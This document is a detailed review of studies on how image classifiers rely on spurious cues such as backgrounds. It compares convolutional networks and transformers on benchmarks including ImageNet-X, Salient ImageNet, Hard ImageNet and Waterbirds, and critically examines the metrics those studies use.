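The first two steps remove answers that aren't really wrong. This is a large correction, since missing labels account for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. The remaining errors determine multi-label accuracy, the share of images where the model's answer matches any class in the picture, averaged over the classes.

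For the third step, the researchers sorted most of the thousand classes by hand into 161 groups of classes that an untrained person might confuse with each other. The fourth step uses CLIP to find similar training images and to check whether a name outside ImageNet's classes fits the object better. The fifth reuses the panel's list of unusual examples.

The order of the steps affects the results because the program assigns an error with two possible causes to the less serious one. A classifier that labels a red fox "Arctic fox" because the fox is standing in snow has made a spurious error, but the program would presumably stop at the third step and record a confusion between similar classes.

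### The list of co-occurring pairs

An error counts as spurious if the wrong answer and one of the true labels are classes that often appear together. To find such pairs, the researchers used a relabelled version of the validation set that allows several labels per image, leaving out the images they would test the models on. Of the remaining images, 6,622 had more than one label, which gave 13,090 label pairs. The researchers then dropped pairs from the same group of similar classes and pairs that appeared only once, which left 1,019 unique pairs.

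The list contains about 0.2% of the 499,500 pairs that a thousand classes can form, so a wrong answer chosen at random would rarely match a listed pair. The list is the same for all 962 models, none of which served as a reference model.

However, a match only shows that a spurious association could explain the error. The program doesn't remove the mountains from the picture to see whether the classifier still answers "ski".

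### A falling number and a rising share

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* reports results separately for organisms (410 classes) and artifacts, or human-made objects (522 classes). For organisms, the share of errors that count as spurious stays roughly constant as multi-label accuracy rises. More accurate models make fewer errors in total, so the number of spurious errors must fall roughly in proportion to that total.

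Spurious correlations account for a larger share of errors on artifacts, and this share rises with accuracy, most steeply among the best models. It reaches 15% for some of these models, making spurious correlations the second largest cause of artifact errors that the program identifies.

The number of spurious artifact errors very likely still falls among the most accurate models. Going from 93% to 98% multi-label accuracy removes 71% of all errors, so the spurious share would have to be 3.5 times as large to keep the number constant. The paper plots the counts on a scale that runs to 200 for each group, but ViT-3B has only 31 spurious errors across all classes and Greedy Soups has 22.

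An invented example shows how the number can fall while the share rises. Suppose two classifiers see the same 10,000 artifact images.

| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 1,000 | 300 |
| Spurious errors | 80 | 45 |
| Other errors | 920 | 255 |
| Spurious share | 8% | 15% |

The stronger classifier makes 44% fewer spurious errors and 72% fewer errors of other kinds, so the spurious share of its errors nearly doubles. This share rises whenever spurious errors fall by a smaller percentage than other errors do. The share is useful for deciding which kind of error to work on next, but the number of spurious errors on a fixed set of images is the right measure of whether better classifiers make fewer of them, and that number falls here.

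The other errors fall quickly, partly because many of a weak model's mistakes have no recognisable cause. If it calls a kettle a boot, the mistake fits none of the first six steps. Above about 93% multi-label accuracy, the unexplained share of artifact errors falls roughly three times as fast as it does below that level. For the best models, the program can explain up to 85% of the errors that remain after the label corrections. As the unexplained errors disappear, the other categories make up more of the total, so the rising share for artifacts is poor evidence that better classifiers rely more on spurious cues.

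The low share for organisms doesn't show that classifiers rely less on spurious cues for animals and plants, either. Confusions between similar classes make up as much as 88% of organism errors, compared with at most 50% of artifact errors. That can leave as little as 12% of organism errors for all other causes combined, and some of these confusions may be cases like the fox in the snow.

The share of errors attributed to spurious correlations also depends on the choice of pictures. The researchers ran the program on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that others had selected because they fooled ResNet-50 networks. Spurious correlations explained at most about 6% of the errors there, probably because each photograph shows only one object, so the program has fewer other objects that could mislead the classifier to match.

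The researchers divided the models by pretraining dataset size, from under 5 million images to over 500 million, to separate the effect of training data from that of accuracy. Among models with the same multi-label accuracy, the differences were modest. Models pretrained on more data had a smaller share of unexplained errors and confused similar classes more often. The researchers suggest that more data helps a model recognise the general kind of object in a difficult picture, even if it picks the wrong class within that kind. They don't single out any effect on spurious errors.

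### How many spurious errors the program finds

The panel's decisions can be used to check the program's. The two agree on 73% of the ViT-3B errors that the program explains, but mostly because they agree on which errors come from similar classes. Of the 52 errors that the panel attributed to spurious associations, the program identified only 7. It left 23 unexplained and attributed the other 22 to similar classes or similar objects outside ImageNet. It also attributed 24 errors to spurious associations that the panel had explained in other ways. For Greedy Soups, the program identified 8 of the 32 errors that the panel attributed to spurious associations.

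The program and the panel disagreed partly because the panel defined its category to include some answers that looked nothing like the true class, whether or not a cue could explain them. The researchers also re-examined the 85 errors to which the program and the panel had assigned different causes, and found the panel's answer clearly better for only 32, although they were judging their own program. The trends above describe errors that match a list of pairs, so errors that a person would call spurious might follow a different trend.

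Because the program only looks at errors, it misses correct answers given for the wrong reason, such as a hummingbird identified by a nearby feeder. The researchers also chose to leave out errors in which a classifier misses a hummingbird because there is no feeder.

Even among errors, the program can only detect cues that are ImageNet classes. ImageNet has classes for alps and coral reefs, but not for feeders, firemen or watermarks. The paper introduces its spurious category with the example of a classifier that predicts "ox" for an image showing only a green pasture. The paper's rule couldn't detect this error, because ImageNet has no pasture class to pair with "ox".

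### Human labels for sixteen factors

Human annotators can record a background even when ImageNet has no class for it. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to compare each of the 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class, the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. One annotator per image marked which of sixteen factors differed, such as pose, size, lighting, texture or background, and described the differences in words. A program then used the description to choose the main factor. The background differed in 35,467 images and was the main factor in 14,743.

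The team measured how much each factor matters to a model with an error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images).

If a model gets 20% of all images wrong and 21% of those with a different background, its ratio for background is 1.05. A ratio of 1 would mean that such images are no harder than the average image.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found much the same strengths and weaknesses across 2,200 models, regardless of architecture or training method. The models handled background, pose and colour well. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of cropping, colour change and blurring, the ratio for background stayed between about 1.02 and 1.10. The paper contradicts itself on whether cropping makes background changes more or less harmful, but the effect is small either way. By contrast, a vision transformer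 with 84% accuracy had ratios above 2 for texture, for objects partly hidden by others, and for unusual subtypes of a class.

These low ratios for background are compatible with the large background gaps in pasted pictures, because a different background isn't necessarily misleading. ImageNet-X counts a hummingbird in front of an unfamiliar hedge as having a different background, while a pasted picture might show the bird underwater.

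Comparing with the average image can also understate the effect of background, since the average image may itself differ from the typical ones in background, texture or something else. In the same ResNet-50 experiments, images that differed mainly in pose had ratios of around 0.75. Images that differed mainly in background were therefore misclassified about 1.4 times as often as those, a larger difference than the ratio of 1.05 suggests.

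Across 209 of the models, overall accuracy predicts accuracy on each factor well. Some of this is arithmetic, because a model that gets every image right also gets every image with a different background right. The error ratio removes this effect, but it can mislead in the same way as the share of spurious errors. If a model's overall error rate falls from 30% to 15% and its error rate on different backgrounds falls from 31% to 16.5%, it makes far fewer mistakes on these backgrounds, but its ratio rises from 1.03 to 1.10. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that error ratios grew with model size across six EfficientNets, and larger EfficientNets are normally more accurate.

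The ratio also favours less accurate models. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) used ImageNet-X to compare two CLIP models with two networks trained on labelled images. The CLIP models had lower error ratios, but they were also less accurate, at 67.0% and 66.3% compared with 85.5% for the other two. A model with 67% accuracy gets 33% of images wrong, so even if it failed on every image with some factor, its ratio would be only 1/0.33, or about 3. For a model with 85.5% accuracy, the limit is nearly 7. Vishniakov and colleagues also do not report a particularly large advantage for CLIP on background.

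### Label errors near the ceiling

Bad labels distort both methods more as accuracy rises, because real mistakes become rarer while the bad labels remain. The 298 images that the panel set aside made up 44% of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes. If the same images counted against a weaker model with 3,000 apparent mistakes, they would make up about 10% of its total.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the original ImageNet labels with corrected ones and found that the original labels tend to be wrong for the same factors on which the best models do poorly. Some of the high error ratio for texture, for instance, may therefore come from mistakes in the labels rather than the models.

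The rule for classifying errors as spurious is especially vulnerable to missing labels because it relies on which classes often appear together. If skis are visible at the edge of a picture but not labeled, the correct answer "ski" will count as a spurious error. This is more likely to happen with newer models, because the experts who added the extra labels worked from the answers of models available up to 2020. Of ViT-3B's 676 apparent mistakes, 221 were answers that no earlier model had given for those images. Vasudevan and colleagues judged that in 140 of these 221 cases, the answer was right or the original label was wrong. Some of the rise in the spurious share of artifact errors could come from similar answers by other recent models that nobody has checked.

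Such answers can be hard to check, even for experts. In one picture, ViT-3B identified a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings as a taxi. The panel worked out the city from a bridge in the background and searched for photographs of that city's taxis. The car's model and number plate matched, so the answer was correct.

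## Convolutional networks and transformers compared

Many of the more accurate classifiers in these comparisons are vision transformers, and many of the less accurate ones are convolutional networks, so some of the apparent effect of accuracy could be an effect of architecture. Researchers disagree about whether transformers are more or less sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks. The largest comparison, which adds noise to parts of each image, found transformers more sensitive, but a study using Waterbirds, the benchmark of birds on land and water, found them more robust.

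### Noise on the object or on the background

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes such as bird, ship and truck. Crowd workers outlined each object, so the researchers could add random noise to the object alone or to everything around it. If a classifier doesn't use a region, noise there shouldn't lower its accuracy.

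Let a_fg be accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the mean of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)).

RFS is the gap between a classifier's accuracy with noise on the background and its accuracy with noise on the object, divided by the largest gap possible at the same mean accuracy. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object does more damage. Suppose a classifier scores 90% with noise on the background and 70% with noise on the object. Its mean is 80%, so the gap could be at most 40 points (100% and 60%), and its RFS is 20/40 = 0.5. A second classifier scores 97% and 91%. Its gap is only 6 points, but with a mean of 94% the gap could be at most 12, so its RFS is also 0.5. Without the normalisation, the second classifier would seem to use the object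 much less, only because noise hardly affects it.

Moayeri and colleagues kept each pretrained network fixed and trained a new last layer for the ten classes, which brought every model above 90% accuracy. They then tested the models at seven noise levels. Robust ResNets had the lowest RFS. Transformers sometimes scored below ordinary ResNets at low noise, but their RFS rose as the noise increased, while the ResNets' RFS stayed roughly constant. DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet alone with heavy data augmentation, scored much lower than the original ViT, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

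The researchers suggest that transformers shift their attention toward the object as the noise increases. But RFS can also rise without such a shift, because it counts errors the classifier makes without any noise. When mean accuracy is above 50%, RFS equals (e_fg − e_bg)/(e_fg + e_bg), where e_fg and e_bg are the error rates with noise on the object and on the background. For example, a hypothetical classifier might get 5% of clean images wrong. If weak noise adds 4 percentage points of error on the object and 1 on the background, RFS is (9 − 6)/(9 + 6) = 0.20. If strong noise adds 20 and 5 points, RFS is (25 − 10)/(25 + 10) = 0.43. The score more than doubles, even though noise on the object adds four times as much error as noise on the background in both cases.

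### Forty-two models and all of ImageNet

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* applies the same formula to 42 models and nearly all of ImageNet's classes. It uses slightly enlarged versions of the regions that activate a robust ResNet-50's core neurons, instead of hand-drawn outlines. The resulting score, called relative core sensitivity (RCS), averages 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, and the two zero-shot CLIP transformers have the lowest scores of all. The researchers conclude that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features and that zero-shot CLIP transformers are "highly susceptible" to them.

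| Model | No noise | Noise outside the core region | Noise on the core region | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 0.20 |
| ViT-T/16 | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 |

The first two rows show how much the conclusion depends on the formula. ResNet-50 loses 7.8 points to noise outside the core region, while DeiT-S/16, a transformer of similar size, loses only 1.6. DeiT-S/16 still gets the lower RCS because it is also robust to noise on the object. Even if it had lost nothing to noise outside the core region, its RCS would have been only 0.30, because its errors on clean images count in the denominator. ViT-T/16, a very small transformer, loses 24 points to noise outside the core region, more than any of the other 41 models, yet it has the highest RCS of any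 transformer.

The same pattern holds more widely among models trained with ordinary supervision. With noise outside the core region, the median transformer loses 2.3 points and the median convolutional network loses 2.7. With noise on the core region, they lose 8 and 34 points. So the families differ mainly in how well they recognise a noisy object, and the average transformer doesn't lose noticeably more than the average convolutional network when the object's surroundings are noisy.

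Some difference remains after allowing for this. Noise outside the core region does at least a quarter as much damage as noise on it for 12 of the 14 supervised transformers, but for only one of the 13 ordinary convolutional networks. A small loss in points also doesn't prove low reliance. A transformer that can recognise a bird through noise can presumably recognise a pond through it too, so it could rely heavily on the pond and lose very little.

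The CLIP figures are also hard to compare with the others because the test images come from ImageNet's own training set, so the ImageNet networks were trained on them and zero-shot CLIP was not. CLIP therefore makes more errors on clean images, which lowers its RCS. Even if noise outside the core region had not affected the CLIP ViT-B/16 at all, its RCS would have been 0.27, about what the supervised ViT-B/16 actually scored. That noise lowers accuracy by 7.3 points for CLIP and 5.2 for the supervised network, while noise on the object lowers it by almost the same amount for both. This suggests that CLIP relies somewhat more on the surroundings, but "highly susceptible" seems too strong.

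The masks may also favour convolutional networks, because they mark the parts of the object to which a ResNet-50 responds, and a transformer may use other parts. If a transformer used a bird's feet and the mask left them out, noise on the feet would count as noise on a spurious feature. RIVAL10's hand-drawn outlines avoid this problem, and the difference between the families was less consistent with them. The noise levels also differ. With pixel values from 0 to 1, RIVAL10 used standard deviations from about 0.12 to 0.82, and the 42-model comparison used only 0.25. At the low end of its range, which includes 0.25, RIVAL10 also sometimes found lower scores for transformers.

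RCS has little relation to accuracy within either family. The rank correlation between RCS and accuracy on clean images is −0.26 for the 14 supervised transformers and −0.12 for the 13 convolutional networks, and with so few models, neither can be distinguished from zero. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, for instance, have nearly the same clean accuracy, but EfficientNet-B4 scores 9 points higher with noise outside the core region.

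### Removing a region altogether

Noise leaves most of a region visible, so removing the region is a stronger test. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi did this in *Hard ImageNet* with 15 classes for which the robust ResNet-50's five most important neurons were all spurious. The classes include snorkel, balance beam, hockey puck and the space bar of a keyboard. The objects are often small or off-centre, and their surroundings are easy to recognise. The researchers collected outlines of the objects and compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-Small, training only a new last layer for the 15 classes.

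| Model | Intact | Object greyed out | Grey box over object | Box filled with nearby background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| DeiT-Small | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |

Both networks can usually predict the class of an object that is missing from the picture, whereas random guessing would be correct 6.7% of the time. The transformer is correct more often, by 8 to 14 percentage points. With its original thousand-class output, DeiT-Small still predicts the missing object's class in over half of the pictures.

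This result seems to show that the transformer relies more on backgrounds, but the other two measures on Hard ImageNet don't consistently support that. With weaker noise, RFS is −0.18 for ResNet-50 and −0.19 for DeiT-Small, so background noise hurts both networks more than noise on the object, and by about the same amount. With stronger noise, the scores are −0.27 for ResNet-50 and −0.35 for DeiT-Small. DeiT-Small's heatmaps, which mark the regions that mattered to each prediction, overlap slightly better with the object. A network can also be good at classifying a scene with the object removed without letting the scene override a visible object, as Xiao and colleagues found with their more accurate networks.

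Removing part of an image also introduces artefacts. Grey boxes are rare in photographs, so a network may go wrong because of the box rather than because of what it hides. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* calls this missingness bias. It could affect convolutional networks and transformers unequally. If transformers are less affected by grey patches, they will keep more of their accuracy whichever region a researcher greys out. They will then seem to rely on the background when the object is grey, and on the object when the background is grey.

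When Moayeri and colleagues greyed out the background in RIVAL10 pictures, transformers did well, while some types of ResNet lost much more accuracy. When they trained new last layers on the greyed pictures, only the transformers' features supported high accuracy. On Hard ImageNet, transformers also did better with the object removed. Both results could arise because transformers tolerate grey patches better, even if they rely on the background as much as ResNets do. That wouldn't explain the results on pictures where nearby background filled the hole left by the object, but those pictures have visible seams and repeated patterns, which might also disturb a ResNet more.

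The cleanest way to remove part of an image is to leave out the patches that cover it, which works for a transformer because it can process a shorter list of patches. Standard convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so researchers can't use this method to compare the two families.

### Waterbirds and the role of pretraining

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, studied what networks learn when a new task contains a strong spurious correlation. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, only 56 of which show a waterbird on land. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background where a network does worst.

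With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the transformer ViT-B/16 reached 89.3%. The best of three BiT networks, which are large convolutional ResNets, reached 80.5% with more than twice as many parameters. ViT-S/16 also beat the BiT network closest to it in size, by 85.5% to 75.1%. In a separate test, the researchers pasted each bird onto both a land and a water background and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. ViT-B/16 kept its answer in 93.9% of the pairs where its first answer was right, and transformers were generally more consistent than the BiT networks.

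However, the advantage depends on the pretraining. Ghosal and Li also tested two other transformer families, DeiT-III and Swin, against BiT and a newer convolutional design, ConvNeXt. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the smallest and largest networks they tested in each family.

| Family | Type | Smallest: ImageNet | Smallest: ImageNet-21k | Largest: ImageNet | Largest: ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
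| DeiT-III | transformer | 65.1% | 76.2% | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| Swin | transformer | 50.7% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 87.5% |
| BiT | convolutional | 63.5% | 75.1% | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 63.2% | 69.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |

When the middle size in each family is included, the six transformers pretrained on ImageNet's thousand classes average 63% and the six convolutional networks average 64%. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the transformers average 81% and the convolutional networks 76%. There is no sign that either architecture has an advantage with the smaller dataset, and the larger dataset improves both by more than the difference between them.

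The ranking also reversed on a second task. Ghosal and Li trained networks to recognise grey hair in photographs of celebrities, where most of the grey-haired people are men. With ImageNet pretraining, the largest BiT network scored 88.3% on its worst group and the largest DeiT-III scored 87.2%. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the same BiT model scored 89.8% and the DeiT-III scored 93.7%.

The effect of model size depends on the pretraining data. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rises with each increase in size in all four families. With ImageNet pretraining, the middle-sized network is the best in all four families, and the largest does slightly worse. Higher average accuracy also doesn't guarantee higher worst-group accuracy. Among the largest networks pretrained only on ImageNet, Swin's average accuracy is 5 points higher than ConvNeXt's, but its worst-group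 accuracy is 4.4 points lower.

The advantage also disappears when the pretrained layers stay fixed and only a new last layer is trained. ViT-B/16 and the largest BiT network then both score 68.3%. The smaller ViTs do much worse than the smaller BiT networks, partly because a single layer on their features can't fit all the training images. Better pretrained features alone therefore don't explain the transformers' success. Ghosal and Li attribute it to the transformers learning more from the few images in which bird and background don't match. When they cut the training set to 480 images, with five waterbirds on land, the largest DeiT-III fell to 60.6% and the largest BiT network to 52.2%.

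Their main comparison still varies more than architecture. The ViT and BiT networks had different pretraining procedures, and the researchers fine-tuned the ViTs with a learning rate ten times higher. These settings may suit each family, but they could explain some of the difference in results.

### Why the results disagree

The noise tests examine associations that a classifier has already learned from ImageNet, where the cue usually helps and is misleading in few images. On Waterbirds, by contrast, all the networks learn a new association, and a few counterexamples in the training set can help them learn to resist it. A family could easily be better at learning from counterexamples without having learned weaker associations from ImageNet.

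Better object recognition also affects the measures differently. A network that recognises birds better will usually have higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even if the background influences it just as much. RCS tends to be lower for a network that can still recognise the object through noise. A strong, noise-tolerant transformer can therefore score higher than a convolutional network on Waterbirds but lower on RCS.

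Training differs between the families in most of these comparisons. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* points out that DeiT, ConViT and Swin share a training recipe with heavy augmentation, which may damage the object in training images and so encourage a network to use the object's surroundings. The difference between the families disappears among the models in its table that were trained by the same method, either DINO or MoCo-v3. Both methods train networks without labels, and the researchers then fitted a last layer with labels. With DINO, two transformers score 0.33 and 0.34 and a ResNet-50 scores 0.34. With MoCo-v3, the transformers score 0.34 and 0.29 and the ResNet-50 scores 0.28.

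The gap between the two families remains in CLIP, where the ResNets average 0.25 and the transformers 0.13. Architecture may therefore matter with some training methods and not with others, although a handful of models is weak evidence for this. Patch size also complicates the comparison, since increasing it from 16 to 32 pixels lowers the supervised ViT-B's RCS from 0.27 to 0.18, a drop of half the average difference between the two families. Moayeri and colleagues found the same effect of patch size on RIVAL10. Transformers also vary widely on other tests, such as the generated pictures of a peafowl with firemen, where Swin-B did far better than ViT-L/16.

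### One transformer trained in three ways

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026, holds architecture fixed by comparing three copies of ViT-B/16. One was trained on labelled images in the usual way, and the other two were trained with DINO and MAE, methods that need no labels.

ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches. The researchers leave out one patch at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. The index is the largest fall from a patch outside the object's bounding box divided by the largest fall from a patch inside it. If the largest fall is 4 points outside the box and 10 points inside it, the index is 0.4. A value above 1 means that the most important patch lies outside the box. A second version uses averages instead of maxima.

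On images that all three networks classify correctly, the index based on maxima averages 0.64 for the supervised network, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The networks rank in the same order on the index based on averages. With over 26,000 images, the gap between DINO and the other two is too large to be due to chance. On images that at least one network gets wrong, the values are much closer, at 0.94 for the supervised network, 0.83 for DINO and 0.84 for MAE.

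These findings are good evidence that training can change which parts of an image a transformer uses, but weaker evidence for ranking the networks by their reliance on spurious cues. A bounding box usually includes some background and sometimes excludes part of the object. Removing one patch also has little effect if its neighbours show the same thing. A network could rely on a large stretch of water without depending on any single patch of it, and the index would miss this.

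The index also varies with the size of the object. For the supervised network, the version based on maxima falls from 0.88 for the smallest boxes to 0.51 for the largest included, while the version based on averages rises from 0.37 to 0.64. A small object has few patches inside its box and many outside, so the largest outside value is more likely to be high by chance. Space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls have the three highest averages on correctly classified images in all three networks, despite the different training methods. Space bars and pucks are also among Hard ImageNet's 15 classes.

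### Texture and shape

Convolutional networks and transformers supposedly also differ in how much they rely on texture. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues claimed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They used an image-editing method to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of an airplane with the texture of clocks. Convolutional networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. Later studies reported a weaker texture bias in transformers.

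In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the pictures gave texture an unfair advantage. The texture covered the background as well as the object and often contained recognisable pieces of shape, such as parts of clocks. Participants in the original experiment also chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to look for shape.

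Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and local shape by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. They tested networks and 20 people on 800 images from 16 everyday categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

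| Classifier | Texture suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| ConvNeXt | 91% | 61% |
| ViT | 92% | 64% |
| Swin | 91% | 71% |
| CLIP ViT | 95% | 76% |
| People | 98% | 76% |

The researchers conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. But the two alterations aren't equally strong. By their measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture information, whereas shuffling leaves only 18% of the shape information. The basic ResNet-50 might lose much more accuracy if a filter removed texture as thoroughly as shuffling removes shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may impair some networks more than others.

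Comparisons between networks are safer when the images are altered in the same way, and in these comparisons training seems to matter more than whether a network is convolutional or a transformer. When image pieces are shuffled, a modern training recipe raises ResNet-50's score from 28% to 62%, close to ViT's 64%, although ViT has more than three times as many parameters. Some of that gain may come from augmentations in the recipe that resemble the test. Architecture may still contribute, since EfficientNet scores only 24%.

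Neither side of this dispute shows whether convolutional networks or transformers rely more on spurious associations, because texture can be a core feature or a spurious one. A zebra's stripes are part of the zebra, so a classifier that identifies zebras by their stripes is using a core feature, even if a person would also look at the outline. In satellite images, texture can be most of what defines a class such as farmland, and Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on such images rely on texture more heavily. Texture is spurious when it belongs to something else, such as the grass behind a cow. The original test pictures put the same texture on the object and the background, so they can't show whether a classifier that prefers texture is relying on the object's or the background's.

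## Accuracy, training data or training method: which one changes reliance

More accurate classifiers differ in architecture, but they also tend to have more parameters, more training data and newer training recipes, which are settings such as how long training lasts and how it alters the pictures. If these classifiers rely less on spurious cues, any of those differences could be the reason.

Suppose three classifiers trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes have accuracies of 79%, 80% and 81%, and each loses 12 points when the background changes. Three others, pretrained on a larger dataset, have accuracies of 85%, 86% and 87%, and each loses 8 points. Across all six, the correlation between accuracy and the drop is −0.96, but within each group the drop is the same at every accuracy. The extra data is a confounder, because it both raised accuracy and reduced reliance, while accuracy itself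 had no effect.

Something like this may well have happened in the comparisons so far. For example, pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved scores on Spurious ImageNet by more than the accuracy gain seemed to explain.

### Sorting photographs by their spurious cues

Moayeri and colleagues compared 89 classifiers using only unaltered photographs, which avoids the problems of pasting and noise. They ranked the images in each class by how strongly the class's spurious cues appear. For "otter", photographs full of water come first and those of otters on land come last.

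The sorting relies on the neurons of the robust ResNet-50 in which people had labelled 630 spurious pairs. If S is the set of neurons labelled spurious for a class, the "spuriosity" of an image x is

spuriosity(x) = average over the neurons i in S of (r_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i,

where r_i(x) is the neuron's output for the image, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that output over the class. Suppose "otter" has one neuron for water and one for reeds. If the water neuron is 2 standard deviations above its otter average and the reed neuron is 1 below, the photograph's spuriosity is 0.5.

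For each class, the spurious gap is a classifier's accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. Moayeri and colleagues averaged it over the 357 classes with at least one labelled spurious cue. For all 89 classifiers, accuracy was 10% to 30% lower when the cues were absent.

They found a strong correlation between accuracy on the top images and accuracy on the bottom images, but didn't report how the gap between the two varies with overall accuracy. The correlation could be equally strong whether the gap shrinks or grows as classifiers improve. For example, the gap shrinks if accuracy on the bottom images rises by 1.2 points for every point on the top images, and grows if it rises by only 0.8 points.

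The average gap may also understate reliance. In 15.7% of the classes, the classifiers did worse when the cue was present. Accuracy on "car wheel", for example, was 54.2 points lower on the images with the highest spuriosity, presumably because those images show most of a car and the classifiers name the car instead. A classifier that relies heavily on car bodies would have a large negative gap for this class, which would offset positive gaps in other classes.

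### Does the data decide which cues a classifier uses?

Moayeri and colleagues were more interested in which classes had large gaps. Across classes, the gaps of two classifiers had an average correlation of 0.69. The variance of the gap was 3.1 times larger across classes than across classifiers. They concluded that a classifier's training data matters far more than its training method.

They found similar agreement when they altered the images. They greyed out, blurred or scrambled the regions behind all 5,000 labelled class-neuron pairs, both core and spurious, and measured the change in accuracy for a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-Small. The two networks' accuracy changes had a correlation of 0.72, although one network is convolutional and the other is a transformer.

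These results fit the conclusion but don't establish it. All the classifiers except the CLIP models were trained on ImageNet, so the comparison includes little variation in training data. Classifiers trained on the same data had similar weaknesses, but the comparison can't show how much those weaknesses would change with other data.

The ratio of 3.1 is also hard to interpret, because averaging hides differences between classifiers. Suppose each classifier has quirks that move its gap up or down by about 10 points in each class. If those quirks are independent across classes, they would shift its average gap over 357 classes by only about 10/√357 ≈ 0.5 points. Two classifiers could therefore rely on quite different cues and have nearly the same average gap.

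Chance differences between photographs have the opposite effect on the class gaps. If a classifier recognises 80% of a class's images regardless of the cue, the difference in accuracy between two random sets of ten images has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult photographs, so some of this noise would look like a weakness they all share. Moayeri and colleagues report that their results are stable when they change the number of images, but larger sets still include the same photographs.

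CLIP provides better evidence for the role of data. Zero-shot CLIP models differed most from other classifiers in their class-wise gaps, and they did much better on the bottom images than their accuracy on the top images would predict. Training a new last layer on ImageNet, with CLIP's image encoder kept fixed, shrank this advantage considerably. Since the encoder was unchanged, training the last layer on ImageNet's labelled images must have restored some of the reliance, unless the advantage shrank because a trained layer replaced text matching.

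At the other extreme, adversarially trained (robust) ResNets did worse on the bottom images than the trend predicts. (The paper's introduction mistakenly swaps CLIP and these ResNets.) This looks like an effect of the training method. But the cues and the rankings also came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so part of the result could come from testing similar models on that model's own associations. Earlier work with other tests found the same weakness, so this similarity is less likely to be the whole explanation.

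In the most direct test, which changed little besides the data, Moayeri and colleagues continued training only the last layer of five trained networks, using the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity from each of the 357 classes. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, while overall accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points. Training on 100 random images from each class did not close the gap, so the choice of images must have caused the improvement.

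This is strong evidence that data affects reliance, but it has two limits. The new training images and the test images were selected using the same neurons, so the networks may have improved only on cues that those neurons detect. A gap can also close because accuracy falls on the images that show the cue, even if the classifier gets no better at recognising otters on land.

### One architecture and 48 ways to train it

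If reliance depended almost entirely on data, training the same architecture on the same data in different ways should make little difference. Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), compared 48 versions of ResNet-50, all trained only on ImageNet images. The training methods included heavy augmentation, adversarial training, learning without labels, and several newer recipes.

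Gavrikov and Keuper measured general visual preferences, not spurious associations. They measured shape bias using pictures in which an object's shape and texture conflict. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, out of those that follow either shape or texture. They also measured how much accuracy remains when a filter leaves only coarse structure or only fine detail, and they added noise at different scales to find the "critical band", the range of scales at which noise prevents recognition.

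They then tested whether these preferences predict accuracy on four kinds of images: ordinary ImageNet-like pictures, distorted or unusually difficult photographs, drawings and other renditions, and images with small changes meant to fool the model.

| Preference | What it predicted across the networks | What it didn't predict |
|---|---|---|
| Shape over texture | lower accuracy on ordinary pictures | the other three kinds in any consistent way |
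| Coarse structure | better resistance to malicious changes | the other three kinds |
| Fine detail | better results on the first three kinds, up to a point | resistance to malicious changes, reliably |
| Narrow critical band | better results on ordinary and distorted pictures, but less resistance to malicious changes | drawings, except weakly |
| Centre of the critical band | nothing | all four kinds |

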